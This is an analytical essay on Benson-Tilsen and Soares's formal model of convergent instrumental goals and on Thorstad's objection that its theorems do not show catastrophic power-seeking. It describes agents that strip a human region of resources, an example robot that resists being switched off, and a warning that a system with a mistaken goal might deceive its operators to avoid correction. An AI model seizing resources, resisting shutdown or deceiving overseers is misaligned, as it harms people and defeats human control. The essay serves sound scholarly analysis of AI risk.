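# Thorstad's objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model of convergent instrumental goals

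## Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model and what it proves

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some means, such as resources or survival, serve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence use it to argue that a powerful system could do great harm without any hostile aim, because almost any aim gives it a reason to gather resources that people also need. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave this argument one of its earliest mathematical forms in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent takes resources from parts of the universe whose condition makes no difference to its goal. The philosopher David Thorstad, who named this model the Regional Allocation Model, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that its theorems do not justify a forecast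 of catastrophe.

The informal argument predates the formal model. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example, from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built only to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More matter, energy, space and time would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of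 an agent's goal being realized, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, since an agent that can't easily acquire resources, or that faces rivals of similar power, may not gain enough from expansion to justify it. But a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, and we should not assume that it would stop when this conflicted with human interests.

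Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director. They wanted a formal version of the argument because the existing arguments were purely philosophical and divided readers, some of whom found the conclusion obvious and others preposterous. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), described the aim as adding precision to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments and testing them in simple settings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented the work as a poster at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They wrote that the theorems are not difficult and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find them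 trivial.

### The model

The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states at each time step. At every step, the agent chooses one action for each region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state from its current state and that action, so regions don't directly affect one another.

A common pool of resources connects the regions. At each step the agent divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, never giving the same item to two of them. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. A second rule determines which resources come back, and these, together with whatever the agent held in reserve, make up the pool for the next step. The notion of a resource is deliberately broad. It includes energy and matter, but also machines and techniques, since owning one can make new actions possible.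 The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until it has obtained and spent the resources that stand for the trip.

A strategy is a complete list of the agent's actions and resource allocations, from the first step to the last, when the agent halts everywhere. It is feasible if the agent has enough resources for each action when it takes that action. Halting requires no resources, so the agent always has at least one action available.

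The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the universe a number. The number for the whole is the sum of separate numbers for the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Utility depends only on the final state. (Thorstad's restatement instead adds up utility over all the time steps.) What happens to a region along the way therefore has no value or disvalue in itself, and delay alone does not lower utility. The agent adopts a feasible strategy with the highest final utility. When several strategies tie for best, Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open which one it adopts and study the whole set. The model has no probabilities, so each action has one definite result, and the agent chooses as if it knew every result.

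Dividing the universe into regions lets Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that is indifferent to what happens in some region, and then ask whether such an agent would leave that region alone. They need a few definitions to do this.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility is the same whatever state that region is in. It acts there only for the sake of results elsewhere.

A *null action* produces no new resources, meaning that any resources the agent gets back from the region are ones it put in. A non-null action produces at least one new resource. The distinction depends only on whether the action produces new resources, so a null action may completely change the region's state, and a non-null action may do no damage.

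A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region that never uses up the resources put into it and at some point yields more. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal condition is stricter than this example suggests, because every step of a cheap lunch must return what went into it. A panel that uses energy now and returns it ten steps later would not qualify unless one treats the whole cycle as a single step.

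Finally, a cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy assigns to the region in question or leaves unassigned.

### The three theorems

In Theorem 1, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that there is an optimal strategy and a cheap lunch in region *i* compatible with it. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, then some optimal strategy has a non-null action there.

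The proof starts with an optimal strategy. If that strategy already includes a non-null action in region *i*, the claim holds. If not, its actions in region *i* can be replaced with the cheap lunch while its actions in the other regions stay the same. The cheap lunch uses only spare resources and returns them at each step, so the resource pool is never smaller than under the original strategy, and the actions in the other regions remain possible. Those regions therefore end up exactly as before. Region *i* may end up different, but its state does not affect utility, so the new strategy has the same utility as the original and is also optimal.

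A corollary covers free lunches, which are compatible with every strategy because they need no resources. The result then holds for any agent that is indifferent to the region, whatever else its utility function contains.

Under Theorem 1, leaving the region alone may be just as good as taking its resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that it is hard to rule out that an agent will take resources from a region to which it is indifferent.

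Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region *i*. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in the other regions with no resources from region *i*. Suppose there is a strategy *b* for those other regions with U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with *b* and supplies the extra resources *b* requires at the time it requires them. Then *every* optimal strategy for the agent includes at least one non-null action in region *i*.

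The proof compares plans that take only null actions in region *i* with a plan that combines the cheap lunch with *b*. Plans of the first kind get no new resources from region *i*, so they can score at most *u* in the rest of the universe. The second plan is feasible and scores U(b) there, which is more than *u*. Region *i* adds the same constant to both totals, so no plan of the first kind can be the best.

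Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δ be the utility of region *i*'s best state minus the utility of its worst. If the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, with the last one strengthened to U(b) > u + Δ, then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region *i*.

In the worst case, taking the cheap lunch leaves region *i* in the state the agent ranks lowest, while a plan that takes nothing from the region leaves it in the state the agent ranks highest. The first plan then loses Δ in region *i* but gains more than Δ elsewhere, so its total utility is still higher.

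Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Theorem 3 a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. If real actions exist that produce more resources than they consume, and those resources open up further useful actions, then most agents will have a strong incentive to take them. An agent will hold back only if its utility function over the region strongly discourages it. The theorem proves less than the word "strip", which they use later in the paper, suggests. It guarantees only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the region. How much the agent takes, and the state it leaves the region in, depend on the details of the case.

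### A case in the Bit Universe

The authors supply such details in a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of *m* symbols, each of them 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. In each region and at each step the agent can burn one bit, a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by that region's weight. (In Thorstad's restatement only 1s can serve as fuel.)

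Take two regions of four bits: *h*, the human region, which starts as 1111, and *g*, which starts as 0000. The agent has no energy in store. Give *h* weight 0 and *g* weight 1, so that the agent is indifferent to *h* and gets one point for every 1 in *g*. Its best strategy goes like this:

| After step | h | g | Energy in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1111 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | X111 | 0000 | 1 |
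| 2 | XX11 | 1000 | 1 |
| 3 | XXX1 | 1100 | 1 |
| 4 | XXXX | 1110 | 1 |
| 5 | XXXX | 1111 | 0 |

The agent burns all of *h* and scores 4. If it left *h* alone, it would have to get its energy from *g*, burning one 0 to flip another. Doing this twice leaves *g* as 11XX, for a score of 2. In the terms of Theorem 2, burning *h* is a free lunch, *u* is 2 and U(b) is 4, so every optimal strategy takes something from *h*. In this case every optimal strategy takes all of *h*, because four flips need four units of energy and any unit from *g* would destroy a bit that the agent wants to set to 1.

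If the weight on *h* is raised to 0.25, the four 1s in *h* are worth 1 point in total, so Δ is 1. Sparing *h* gives 2 + 1 = 3, and burning it gives 4 + 0 = 4. Since 4 exceeds 2 + 1, the condition of Theorem 3 holds. The agent still burns the whole region, although it would prefer to keep those 1s if doing so didn't lower its score elsewhere. Other weights or starting strings can change the outcome.

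Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result for the indifferent case. If the regions outside *h* start with at least *m* zeros in total, and the agent gives all of those regions positive weight, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h* or all but one. This is because a strategy that leaves two bits in *h* unburned can always be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere at the end, the agent could have burned one of the two bits to flip it. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned an outside bit for fuel, since the bits it burned in *h* did not supply enough energy for all the flips. It could have burned one of the two spare bits instead and used the other, if necessary, to set the saved outside bit to 1.

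When the weight on *h* is positive, a similar argument shows that the agent ends with at most one 0 in *h*, because if there were two, it could burn one to flip the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave region *h* alone, whatever its values are. That is slightly too strong, because if *h* starts as 1111 and the weight on it is heavy enough, the agent has no reason to change it. Their main point still holds. The agent pushes each region towards an extreme determined by its own utility function, and that extreme is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, which they describe as complicated and independent of the agent's.

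### The authors' conclusions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then respond to people who expect powerful AI to be harmless by default. One of them is the physicist Frank Tipler (2015), who argued in *AI's Will Save Us All* that there is no reason for violence between humans and AIs because AIs will have the whole universe to expand into and "will leave the Earth, and never look back". Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that sunlight may well be easier to harvest in the asteroid belt, but an agent can harvest it both there and on Earth. To show that the agent would ignore the Earth, one has to show that stripping the biosphere as well would use more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. Citing figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, they estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds biomass containing about 10⁸ joules of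 chemical energy, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They add that humans have readily extracted a surplus from the biosphere.

This is a good answer to Tipler's argument as he gave it, but it rests on the condition U(b) > u. If the rest of the universe already gave the agent the best result its utility function allows, resources from the Earth would be of no use to it and Theorem 2 would not apply. The reply therefore works only for an agent that can always use more resources.

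Others had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful systems would behave ethically to reap the gains from trade, and in 2008 Mark Waser described ethics as an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept part of this. Their agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would, which they think is reasonable to expect of a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if an agent had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and could gain far more by rearranging the human region, for instance by spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, it would readily do so, with little regard for whether the region stayed habitable. None of the three theorems is about trade. Their conclusion about the more powerful agent follows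 from the assumption that the agent maximizes and the premise that taking yields more than trading.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that there are two ways to avoid dangerous behaviour. The first is not to build powerful autonomous agents that maximize a utility function or do something close to it. Research on "limited optimization" explores this option, though they warn that its oldest proposal, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of utility, may not be safe, because a plan to build a second, powerful agent could also meet the threshold. The second is to give the agent a goal that creates the right incentives towards the regions where humans live. Soares had elsewhere recommended combining the two. They call it untenable to build powerful agents that are meant to have large effects on the world by themselves and that maximize goals leaving out part of what humans value.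 They write that, by default, such systems cannot be expected to cooperate with humans or to ignore them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, called the model "a great start" towards a rigorous science of goal-driven systems.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. They concede that real physics has no sharp boundaries between regions, and that an agent able to find the very best strategy is more or less omniscient, while any real system has to rely on heuristics and approximations. The theorems may therefore have little bearing on which strategies a particular limited system will find. They remain confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer would very likely strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how, but they cannot say under what conditions a limited agent would start to behave this way.

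The agent is also outside the universe it acts on. No region contains it, and nothing in the basic model can damage it or make it smarter. This makes self-preservation and self-improvement, two of Omohundro's main drives, awkward to express. One could represent death by stipulating that the agent loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares regard such devices as ad hoc. They conclude that powerful systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves and amass resources, but they have a theorem only for the claim about resources.

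Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their treatment of other agents is just as crude. The model can include other agents only if we assume that the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions in a region, whether or not anyone lives there. The humans in region *h* are therefore part of the rule that determines the region's next state from its present one, and the agent has already accounted for any resistance from them in choosing its strategy.

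## Thorstad's case that the model does not show catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad argues that the proofs, which he does not dispute, lend very little support to the claim that AI systems are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree. In his view, that claim still rests on informal argument, as it did before Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved the theorems.

Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a former research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. In *Blog update* (2023), Thorstad introduced the blog Reflective Altruism as a place to discuss disagreements with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has put much effort into reducing risks from AI. In November 2024, the institute published Thorstad's working paper on power-seeking theorems, which are mathematical results offered to support the claim that artificial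 agents will tend to seek power. The paper examines Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems and a later set by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

Thorstad's objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's MIRI model appears in the 2024 paper. Thorstad (2024), in a later *Blog update*, announced a series of posts on that paper and predicted that referees would cut the discussion of the model. Thorstad reports that an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper, partly out of worry that publishing a criticism would lend legitimacy to the arguments it criticized. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) leaves the model out, though Thorstad mentions in a footnote that a longer version, available on request, argues against it.

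### Three claims about instrumental goals

Thorstad starts from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning roughly that they make plans and act on them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
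4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, and Thorstad drops the conditions for simplicity. Thorstad attacks the support for the premises about alignment and power-seeking, because defenders of both appeal to instrumental convergence. They say that misaligned systems will seek power because power is useful for so many goals, and that alignment is difficult because it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve. One could also attack the argument at many other points, such as the claim that such systems will be feasible by 2070.

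Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom combines in his statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom presents the second as a consequence of the first. As Thorstad points out, several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

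Goal Pursuit doesn't follow automatically from Goal Realization, because an agent usually has more than one goal. Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether Goal Pursuit follows therefore depends on what else the agent cares about and how much.

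Even Goal Pursuit would not be enough for Carlsmith's conclusion, because it does not specify how far agents would pursue these things. Almost everyone pursues money to some extent, but far fewer people pursue it when doing so greatly harms others. Very few want permanent control over humanity, and most would find it unappealing even if they could have it. The argument therefore requires *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to an extent that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

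Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can accommodate the scruples of an honest person in the bank example. Suppose that the final state of the region containing the bank includes whether a robbery took place. An honest person assigns a very low value to the states with a robbery, so Δ, the difference between the best and worst states of that region, is larger than anything the money could add elsewhere. The condition of Theorem 3 then fails, and the theorem does not imply anything about whether this person will rob the bank. The dispute is therefore about which scruples a powerful AI system would have.

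### What the theorems support

Theorems 1 and 2 apply to an agent that is indifferent to the human region. Thorstad accepts the theorems for such an agent, but replies that we already knew a system with no concern for humanity would not treat humanity well. Thorstad compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning with little concern for their welfare. Carlsmith's argument needs a result about a wide variety of agents, including agents that do care about people.

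Thorstad objects that the model's result is obvious and that its scope is limited. The first objection is weak, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that the model "is not intended to be surprising", and they were answering people such as Tipler who denied what Thorstad takes to be obvious. The objection about scope is more serious, because a theorem about indifferent agents bears on a forecast only if there is reason to expect such agents, and the model gives no reason to expect them.

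Theorem 3 covers agents that care to some degree about the human region, *h*, so it might seem to fill the gap. Thorstad extracts from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's discussion of the Bit Universe a premise called *Tradeoff Likelihood*, which is that any superintelligent agent is likely to encounter some option that drains resources from *h* to benefit other regions and that the agent regards as better than leaving *h* alone. A second premise, *Value Maximization*, is that the agent takes an option if it judges that taking it is better than not taking it. Together, these premises imply that superintelligent agents are likely to spend some of *h*'s resources elsewhere at some point.

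Thorstad finds this conclusion neither surprising nor threatening, since most actors sometimes can and should move resources from one region to another. A government does so when it taxes a rich province to pay for hospitals in a poor one. An argument for catastrophe requires *Catastrophic Tradeoff Likelihood*, which adds that the option takes enough from *h* to disempower humanity permanently. An agent may be willing to make some tradeoffs at *h*'s expense without being willing to make that one.

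The gap is wider than Thorstad makes it. Theorem 3 is a conditional statement about a given agent in a given universe, and it assigns no probabilities to utility functions or universes, so it cannot by itself establish even Tradeoff Likelihood. It also guarantees only a single action in *h*, which might do no harm, so its conclusion is weaker than a drain on *h*. Yet Benson-Tilsen and Soares say in their introduction that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources". That claim comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and none of the three theorems proves it.

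The Bit Universe does better on the question of degree, since an indifferent agent there usually burns nearly all of *h*. If the bits stand for the things people need to live, this is a catastrophic tradeoff. So the model contains agents that would ruin the human region, but it gives no reason to think that most superintelligent agents would resemble them.

For agents that do care about *h*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a reason to expect harm, which is that human preferences are independent of the agent's. They cite Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for this claim. Thorstad calls it important but says that the theorems do not clearly support it. This seems right, because if the agent's utility function happened to agree with what people want for *h*, people might like the extreme to which it pushed the region. The prediction of harm therefore depends on the independence of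 the two sets of preferences, which the model assumes.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad's more general case consists of five challenges to power-seeking theorems. One, designer neutrality, concerns how little these theorems assume about the agent's designers. The other four concern what the theorems establish, the kind of agent they describe, and how easily designers could remove the danger.

Thorstad uses "premise shifting" to mean proving something other than the premise the argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about the goals that artificial agents will pursue, while Catastrophic Tradeoff Likelihood is about how they will divide resources between regions. Thorstad grants that the second claim, if true, would justify concern about existential risk, but the concern would then come from a general fact about tradeoffs of a kind that moral philosophers have discussed for decades.

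Philosophers have asked when one may take from some individuals, nations, generations or species to benefit others, and many want to rule out the most extreme answers. Robert Nozick's "utility monster", for example, gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a theory which only adds up utility would imply that it should get everything. An agent that strips *h* because the same energy does more good elsewhere treats the rest of the universe much like a utility monster. Philosophers who reject this result may accept constraints that forbid certain acts whatever the total gain, or give extra weight to those who are worse off. Some deny that creating new people is a benefit, in which case an agent could not justify taking resources from *h* by pointing to the populations it would use them to create.

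Thorstad then asks what Benson-Tilsen and Soares add to this literature. They might say that superintelligent agents could perform new kinds of acts, or would decide differently from the people and governments that philosophers usually discuss. Thorstad finds no argument for the first claim, because most of their discussion concerns simple transfers of resources.

That is a little ungenerous, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares do describe a new situation. Voters, courts or neighbouring states can usually resist a government that proposes a ruinous transfer, but nobody can prevent an agent with a decisive strategic advantage from rearranging the human region. But they introduce this advantage as a supposition, which gives no reason to expect that any agent will have it.

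A better reply is that the theorems do concern instrumental goals. In the model, an agent need not value energy or matter for its own sake. It takes them from *h* because they make better results possible in other regions, and this holds for every utility function that satisfies the condition of Theorem 3. This amounts to a conditional form of Goal Pursuit, so the charge that the theorems address a different subject is overstated. They do stop short of the catastrophic claim, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly concede when they add that they have not shown powerful AI systems to be "necessarily dangerous".

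### The wise fool problem

The novelty might lie in the agent rather than in the acts. Thorstad takes up an older complaint about arguments for AI risk, made by Ben Goertzel, Richard Loosemore and others. They object that the system in these arguments is wise enough to defeat humanity from a weak starting position and against active opposition, but too foolish to recognize or respond to the reasons against doing so.

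Applied to the model, the complaint becomes a dilemma. If superintelligent agents have preferences as simple as those of the agent in the Bit Universe, which only counts 1s, they will have trouble avoiding terrible tradeoffs, but only because Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled them that way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would need to give a reason to think that real superintelligent agents would be so simple. If the agents are instead sophisticated, they can consider and adopt the ways of resisting tradeoffs that philosophers have worked out, which removes the last explanation of what is new about the threat.

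Thorstad's general version of the challenge is aimed largely at models that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. It hardly applies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where the agent does not learn because it already knows the result of every action. The simplicity of the Bit Universe is also specific to that example. Under Theorem 3, the agent can assign any numbers to the states of a region, so its values concerning *h* can be as intricate as a human's.

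This suggests an answer to the dilemma. The modelled agent may know exactly what people think of its plan and still rank the plan first, because its utility function gives their opinion little or no weight. It therefore isn't foolish in the sense of failing to understand something. An agent can consider a moral constraint without adopting it, and a maximizing agent will adopt one only if doing so raises its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related point with a chess program. A weaker player can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, and more computing power makes the win more certain without giving the program any other aim.

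The answer explains how an agent could be both wise and dangerous, but Thorstad asks for more than that. A chess program aims only at winning because its programmers gave it that aim. How people build and train sophisticated general systems determines whether those systems would have goals that leave out most of what people care about, and the model does not represent building or training.

### Threat durability

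A danger that designers could easily remove gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. Thorstad therefore asks for a durable threat, and doubts that the model describes one, because ethics and decision theory offer ways of resisting tradeoffs that it seems designers could build into an agent.

Thorstad mentions three possible changes to the agent. One could bound its utility function, so that gains elsewhere cannot grow without limit. One could make it risk-averse, so that it gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Or one could try to make it sensitive to side-constraints, which rule out certain acts however much good they would do.

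Bounded utility, risk aversion and side-constraints do not help equally within the model. Every utility function already has a maximum, because the number of states is finite, so a bound stops the agent from stripping *h* only if it is low enough that the agent would lose more in *h* than it could gain elsewhere. Risk aversion changes nothing, because each action has one definite result. Side-constraints work well, because the gains elsewhere are finite. A designer can give every state of *h* that records a forbidden act a penalty larger than all of those gains, and the agent will then avoid the act whenever it can.

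Thorstad also proposes a simpler solution in case the more complex ones prove too difficult. The agent would estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Alternatively, it would ignore every act for which γ falls below some threshold.

Suppose that a plan to strip the Earth is worth 1,000 to the agent and has a γ of 0.01, while a harmless plan is worth 50 and has a γ of 0.99. Multiplied by γ, the first plan scores 10 and the second 49.5, so the agent chooses the harmless one. If stripping the Earth were worth 10,000, it would score 100 and win. Multiplying by γ² instead would lower its score to 1, against about 49 for the harmless plan, but the destructive plan would win again if it were worth one million. Weighting therefore protects people only up to some level of gain. A minimum γ of, say, 0.9 would exclude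 the destructive plan however much it was worth, provided that the agent estimates γ correctly.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept much of this, because Thorstad's fixes are versions of the two remedies they recommend, which are to build a different kind of agent or give the agent a better goal. They disagree with Thorstad about how hard these remedies are to carry out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that it was "not yet at all clear" how to design systems that reliably avert convergent instrumental incentives, and warned that a system with a mistaken goal might deceive its operators to stop them from correcting it.

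Forbidding the agent to take resources from the human region *h* would not be enough to protect it. In the model, a null action can also do damage, so the agent could obey this rule and still leave *h* uninhabitable. The rule has to describe the harm itself, so the designer must either specify which states of *h* are acceptable or rely on the agent's estimate of what people would say.

Even so, the theorems do not show how often designers would fail at this. Thorstad grants that much could doubtless be said in reply to the proposed fixes, but thinks any such reply would go far beyond what Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved. Their paper supports the objection on this point, since it presents the design of safe goals as a question for future research.

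### Amorality

The remaining challenge concerns moral understanding and motivation. Thorstad cites studies in which existing AI systems reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, and concludes that we can't simply assume that a superintelligent system would fail to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. It might see this and not care, but that also needs an argument. One would also have to show that its morals would be deficient enough for it to permanently disempower humanity, not just imperfect, as everyone's are.

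Thorstad's 2026 paper adds a small demonstration based on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system meant to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run trials. Thorstad told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would consider doing this. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering, not to cause needless harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a nearly identical example, in which a system built to cure cancer kidnaps people as test subjects.

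The exchange is good evidence that such a system can understand an instruction in light of its purposes. It is weaker evidence about motivation, because the system was answering a question and had no trials to run. The danger in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also does not come from a lack of understanding. They would agree that an agent moved by the right moral reasons is safe, since one of their remedies is to give the agent a goal of that kind. But they do not show that powerful systems would lack such motives unless designers took special care, and their conclusion about what such systems will do "by default" depends on this.

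Thorstad also argues that if the agent's tradeoffs are morally wrong, the agent is failing to respond to the reasons that make them wrong. An agent that did respond to those reasons would no longer seem disposed to cause a catastrophe. But if gains elsewhere justify the tradeoffs, it is unclear that the result is a catastrophe. Some recent definitions count an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if it is bad, whereas some earlier ones counted the permanent disempowerment of humanity whatever else happened.

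This last step has more force against Carlsmith's final premise than against the model, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not use the notion of existential catastrophe. They say that an agent like theirs would not bring about desirable outcomes for humans, which could be true even if the best moral theory approved of what the agent did.

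## Which assumptions produce the result

Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly built convergence into their model, whose three theorems follow from the definitions in a few lines. They argue that resources "are never detrimental" because they can only widen the agent's choices, and their definitions guarantee this. The agent can leave any item unused, storage uses up no resources, and no rival reacts to the size of the agent's stock. But these assumptions alone don't give the agent a reason to take resources from people.

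Changing the Bit Universe case one assumption at a time shows where that reason comes from. In the baseline, *h* starts as 1111, *g* starts as 0000, and the agent gets one point for each 1 in *g* and nothing for *h*. The agent burns all of *h* and scores 4, whereas it would score 2 if it left *h* alone.

### A goal that more resources would serve

Suppose the agent's utility stops rising once *g* contains two 1s. It can then reach its maximum utility, 2, without touching *h*, by burning two of the 0s in *g* to flip the other two. Theorem 2 requires a plan with U(b) > u, and no such plan exists, so the theorem no longer applies. Theorem 1 still applies, because burning *h* remains a free lunch and the agent remains indifferent to *h*. Some optimal strategies therefore burn *h* and others don't, and the model doesn't determine which the agent adopts. Any positive weight on *h* would make the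 agent leave it alone, since burning a bit there would lower its utility with no gain in return. Without the cap, the weight has to exceed 0.5 per bit before the agent leaves *h* alone.

If utility instead stops rising at three 1s, the danger returns. The agent needs three flips, and *g* can supply only one unit of energy, from its fourth bit, so at least two units must come from *h*. The danger depends on whether the agent can fully achieve its goal with what it already has, and an agent with a modest goal like this one may still fall short. An agent with an uncapped goal may also have all it can use. For example, if *g* starts as 1111, the agent scores 4 at once and gains nothing from *h*.

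The theorems require the agent to have a goal that resources from *h* would serve better than anything available elsewhere. The agent does not have to care about the whole universe. The baseline agent, for example, cares about only four bits. Thorstad lists bounded utility among the possible remedies, but where the bound has to lie follows from the condition of Theorem 2.

The model leaves out probabilities, which makes a capped goal look safer than it might be. Suppose we add to the model an independent one-in-ten chance that each 1 in *g* disappears before the end, and that utility still stops rising at two. Two 1s then give an expected score of 1.8, while four give 1.996, so an agent that is indifferent to *h* again has a reason to strip it. But the gain is small, and a weight of 0.1 on each 1 in *h* is enough to remove that reason.

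### The cost and extent of taking

Theorem 2 assumes that there is a cheap lunch in *h*, the region where people live. A cheap lunch returns everything the agent puts into it, so the agent can take resources from *h* without a net loss. Thorstad notes this in passing, writing that an unconcerned agent will strip a region of its resources "as long as it is easy to take them".

The Bit Universe has no resistance, since the agent can burn a bit in *h* as easily as a bit in *g*. One can add resistance by requiring the agent to use energy to break into *h* before it can burn anything there. The agent must get this energy by burning 0s in *g*, each of which it could otherwise have turned into a 1.

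- If breaking in costs one unit, the agent burns one 0 in *g*, breaks in, and uses energy from *h* to flip the other three. It scores 3, which still beats 2.
- If it costs two units, the best raid scores 2, and the agent does equally well by staying out.
- If it costs three units, the best raid scores 1, and the agent leaves *h* alone.

In the first case the agent never gets back the unit it spent on breaking in, so the raid is not a cheap lunch and Theorem 2 does not cover it. The agent raids *h* anyway, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for taking but not necessary. A real system could likewise find it worthwhile to take resources from people even if doing so used up some of its own. How much resistance would deter it depends on how much the resources are worth to it and what else it could do with its effort.

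Benson-Tilsen and Soares could write such resistance into their rules for a region, but only resistance that the agent has foreseen. People in the model cannot surprise the agent with an alliance or a second system built to restrain it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The assumption of a cheap lunch fits that kind of agent best.

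The theorems also don't specify how much the agent takes. If *g* starts as 1110 instead of 0000 and each 1 in *h* has a weight of 0.1, the agent can score 3 in *g* without help and 4 with one unit of energy from *h*. It can lose at most 0.4 in *h*, and 4 exceeds 3 + 0.4, so Theorem 3 applies and every optimal strategy takes something from *h*. The best strategy takes exactly one bit, leaving *h* as X111 and scoring 4.3, whereas burning the whole region would score 4. Three-quarters of the region is untouched even though the theorem applies, which supports Thorstad's complaint about degree.

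Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an indifferent agent in the Bit Universe strips *h* almost completely, but this result needs more 0s outside *h* than there are when *g* is 1110. In that case, the agent soon runs out of uses for energy. Outside the Bit Universe, what counts as a single resource-producing action depends on how one draws the regions. If *h* is the whole Earth, putting up one solar panel in a desert would count.

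### Could designers give *h* a high weight?

Thorstad most directly attacks the assumption about the weight on *h*. Thorstad uses the term "designer neutrality" for theorems that assume little or nothing about the people who build the agent. Thorstad argues that such theorems do not show what will probably happen given designers' choices, which is what we want to know. At most they show that designers should use some judgment. Choosing the right goal may be hard, but one has to argue for that. Thorstad adds that, according to results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, assuming little about designers supports Goal Pursuit for only a few things, such as keeping options open.

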